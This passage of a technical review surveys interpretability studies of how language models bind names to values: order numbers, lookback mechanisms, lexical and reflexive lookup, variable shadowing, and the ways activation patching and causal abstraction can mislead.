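In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) connected the marks to the positions. They collected Llama2-7B's vectors for box letters and looked for the main directions in which these vectors vary. In the middle layers, the boxes were arranged along one direction by their order in the prompt, regardless of their letters.

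They then pushed the vector of the first box along this direction. One prompt put coffee in box Z, followed by boxes with a stone, a map, a coat, a string, a watch and meat. Asked what box Z contains, the model gave these answers:

| Steps along the direction | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | coffee | stone | map | map | string | watch | meat |

The coat is missing and the map appears twice. According to Dai and colleagues, this happens because each place in the order occupies a range along the line, so a step of fixed size sometimes stays within a range and sometimes skips one.

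The number is a count of boxes, not tokens, so adding filler words at the start of the prompt doesn't change it. This also explains why the answers hardly changed in an earlier experiment, where Feng and Steinhardt altered the position encoding so that the vectors of two people seemed to trade places in the text. The order was already part of the vectors by then and moved with them.

A model that works this way replaces names with numbers, much as de Bruijn did, but the numbers in Llama2 count from the start of the list. A list of boxes also has no scopes that end.

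### Lookbacks

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, followed the order numbers through a whole computation in Llama-3-70B. In one of their stories, a first character fills a container with beer and a second fills another with coffee, and the question is what the second character believes is in the second container. The model's answer comes about as follows:

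1. In layers 20 to 34, the vectors of the characters and containers hold their order numbers.
2. By layers 33 to 38, the vector at each drink holds the numbers of its character and container, together with the drink's own number.
3. The final position collects the numbers of the character and container in the question. Attention matches them with the numbers stored at the drinks and brings back the number of the right drink, "second".
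4. Between layers 52 and 56, attention uses "second" to fetch the word "coffee".

Steps 3 and 4 are both what Prakash and colleagues call a lookback. The model keeps two copies of the same information, one as an address next to the stored content and one as a pointer at the later position, and attention connects the pointer to the address. The small networks in Exoo and colleagues and in Wu and colleagues do something similar, using variable names as addresses.

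The best evidence for the fourth step comes from a patching experiment. Prakash and colleagues wrote a second story that reversed the order of the characters and containers and used new drinks, so that the answer to the same question was now "tea", the first drink. They then copied the vector at the final position into the run on the original story. Copying it after layer 56 produced "tea", as expected if the vector already held the answer. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 produced "beer", which is the correct answer to neither prompt. At those layers the vector evidently held something like "the first drink", which the rest of the network applied to the original story. This result would be hard to predict with an explanation that didn't include order numbers.

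The study also includes a visibility condition that is a little like scope. The model should answer "unknown" if a character could not see what the other one did, and a sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions" makes that information available. Patching this sentence alone changed the answer up to layer 23, and patching the question alone changed it from layer 31 on. Between those layers, only patching both changed it. Prakash and colleagues explain the gap with a third lookback, whose pointer and address must match. If they had patched only one place at a time, they could have concluded that nothing relevant happens in those layers.

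Each experiment used 80 stories that the model had answered correctly. Every story had two characters, so the model needed only the numbers "first" and "second".

### Three kinds of lookup

With more items, order becomes less reliable. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine models on lists of up to 20 groups and distinguished three ways of finding an answer. One of their examples has these two prompts:

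| | First item | Second item | Third item | Fourth item | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | bottle in C | pen in A | ball in Q | rock in N | Where is the rock? |
| Source of the patch | bottle in Q | ball in A | pen in C | rock in N | Where is the pen? |

They copied the vector at the last position from the second prompt to the first, just before the model retrieves the answer. The new answer depends on what that vector contains:

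- Q, if it contains an order number. The pen is third in the second prompt, and the third box in the original is Q.
- A, if it contains the name "pen", since the pen is in box A in the original. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this the lexical mechanism.
- C, if it contains a pointer to the answer itself. They call this the reflexive mechanism.
- N, if the patch has no effect.

The left-to-right mask makes the reflexive mechanism necessary. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "Tim" cannot contain "tea", because that word comes later. When asked who loves tea, the model therefore cannot find Tim by searching for a vector marked "tea". The vector at "tea" has to keep a pointer back to Tim, which the model retrieves and follows to answer the question.

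Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether the patch copies the finished answer by using a second prompt whose answer did not occur in the original. Patching did not produce that answer, so the vector held a pointer whose target was missing from the original prompt. One layer later, the same patch did produce the answer.

In the version of Gemma 2 with about two billion weights, the answer depended almost entirely on order for the first and last items in a list of 20. For items in the middle, order accounted for only about 20 per cent of answers. Many of the other answers were items close to the one the order number indicated, as if the position were only approximate. Names and pointers identified the middle items more precisely.

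Gur-Arieh and colleagues summed this up in a formula for the score of item i:

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the items that order, name and pointer indicate. N is a bell curve around i_P, and σ, its width, depends on i_P and is largest for items in the middle. A bracket is 1 if the equation inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The weights w_lex and w_ref can differ from item to item. They fitted the formula to patching results and compared its predictions with the model's own probabilities on new combinations. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity was:

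| Formula | Answer comes first in its clause | Answer in the middle | Answer comes last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without order | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without names | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without pointers | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Order alone, with no spread | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| The same probability for every item | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

On average, order alone explains the model's answers less well than treating all items alike. This is weaker evidence against the earlier accounts than it appears, because they rested mostly on lists of two or three items, where order explains the answers well. The patches also make the three signals point to different items. In an ordinary prompt, all three point to the same item, and the model nearly always answers correctly.

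Long stretches of filler text between the items weakened lookup by name and made lookup by order even less precise. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this is one reason models tend to overlook information in the middle of long texts.

Three papers from 2026 refine these findings. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* looks for lookup by order and by name in the query and key vectors of attention heads, where the matching takes place. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* reports a small subspace that records which entity stands in which relation. Steering along it changed the answers even on shuffled text. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* estimates the marks from half of the names and tests them on the other half, so a mark that works on the second half cannot depend on the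 names used to estimate it.

### Renamed and shadowed variables

Renaming a variable consistently should not change the answer whether a model looks up variables by order or by name, because the order stays the same and the new name still matches itself. The two methods should produce different errors, though. A model that uses order should confuse a variable with its neighbours in the list, while a model that uses names should confuse it with variables whose names have similar vectors, wherever they are in the list.

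Order lookup still depends on names, because the model must first use the name in the question to find the right number. Both methods fail if the model does not recognise a new name.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran an experiment similar to inconsistent renaming. They changed the second prompt so that the name in its question did not occur in the original. The patched vector therefore referred to a missing name. Without a usable name or pointer, the model relied on order, and its answers were scattered around the right position.

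Shadowing separates the methods more clearly. Consider this Python program:

```
x = 3
y = 5
def f():
    x = 7
    return x
```

Calling f returns 7, but outside the function x is still 3. These are the values that each procedure would find:

| Procedure | x inside f | x outside f |
|---|---|---|
| The scope rule | 7 | 3 |
| Lookup by name alone | 3 and 7 tie | 3 and 7 tie |
| Lookup by order, with the number of the first x | 3 | 3 |
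| Lookup by order, with the number of the latest x | 7 | 7 |

If the inner variable were called z, every row would give 7 and 3.

The two assignments to x have different order numbers, so an order number can identify a binder where the name x cannot. Some other part of the network must still apply the scope rule to choose the right number. A current language model would very probably answer this short program correctly, but the patching studies do not show how, because their prompts do not bind the same name twice. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used distinct entities throughout, including in a task with Python dictionaries.

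Searches found no causal studies of shadowing, nested functions or quantifiers in pretrained models. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) studies a related problem by patching models as they read code with conflicting cues to its meaning. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) is relevant to reassignment because it studies how models track boxes whose contents change. The models tended to gather the relevant statements when the question came, instead of updating a full record after each change. If they handle variables the same way, both values of a variable assigned twice would remain in the vectors until the model has to use one of them.

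### How patching can mislead

Patching only part of a vector can change a network's answer through a pathway that the network does not use on ordinary prompts. Suppose a vector has two entries, u and w. The network writes the order of a name into u, as 1 or −1, but no later layer reads u. Later layers do read w, which is 0 for every ordinary prompt. Two prompts then give the vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0). If a researcher patches only the diagonal direction, (1, 1), from the second into the first, the result is (0, −1). Because w is now −1, the answer may change, which would wrongly suggest that the network stores the order along the diagonal. Patching the whole vector would give (−1, 0) and leave the answer unchanged.

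Comparing a patch of the whole vector with a patch of only the selected part guards against this mistake. In the lookback study, both patches produced "beer". Feng and Steinhardt's control with random vectors is weaker protection, because it shows that the direction matters but not that the network normally uses it.

Several explanations of the same network can also pass every test. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Méloux and colleagues listed all valid explanations of small networks that compute Boolean functions. They found several circuits that reproduced a network's answers without error, several interpretations of each circuit, and several algorithms that matched the network under interventions. The number of explanations grew with the size of the network, which suggests that the problem is worse for models with billions of weights. The same paper cites evidence that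 rewording the prompts for one task leads researchers to different circuits.

Causal abstraction can also mislead if researchers place no limits on how they match an algorithm to a network. In this approach, they write down an algorithm, match each of its variables with a part of the network, and check whether changing either has the same effect on the answer, as in Prakash and colleagues' account of lookbacks. If the matching can be any function, a sufficiently complicated one could reconstruct the whole lambda term from the network's vectors, compute a variable's binder itself, and return the result as the network's "binder variable". To change this binder variable, it could replace the network's vectors with those of another term that has the desired binder. Any network that answers correctly and keeps enough information about its input would then seem to follow the scope rule, because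 the matching function would apply the rule itself.

The obvious defence is to allow only simple translations. The studies in this section mostly used whole vectors, average differences or a few fixed directions, none of which can parse a term, so the translation cannot be doing the parsing itself. But this requires assuming that the network stores its variables this simply. A network that stored them differently would fail the test even if it followed the rule.

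Supporters of causal abstraction can also accept that explanations are relative. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) argues that a causal model is valid only with an interpretation that specifies what counts as an intervention on each of its variables, and that there is no unique causal representation. Two algorithms that fit the same network then need not contradict each other. This position is reasonable, but it narrows the claims. "The model finds the drink by its order" becomes a statement about certain stories and certain edits, and is little evidence about a program with two variables called x. Heimersheim and Nanda, whose advice *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* cites, similarly treat patching as evidence of a causal contribution in a given set-up, not as a complete explanation of an algorithm.

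A more practical reply is that an explanation can be useful without being unique, as long as it predicts what happens in new cases. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites 2025 work by Sun in which models that used the same circuits across variants of a task also generalised better to longer inputs and new structures. For substitution, it would matter little if an explanation left open whether a network renames binders or uses de Bruijn indices. It would be a more serious problem if the explanation fitted find-and-replace equally well, and more patching on prompts with distinct names would not solve it.
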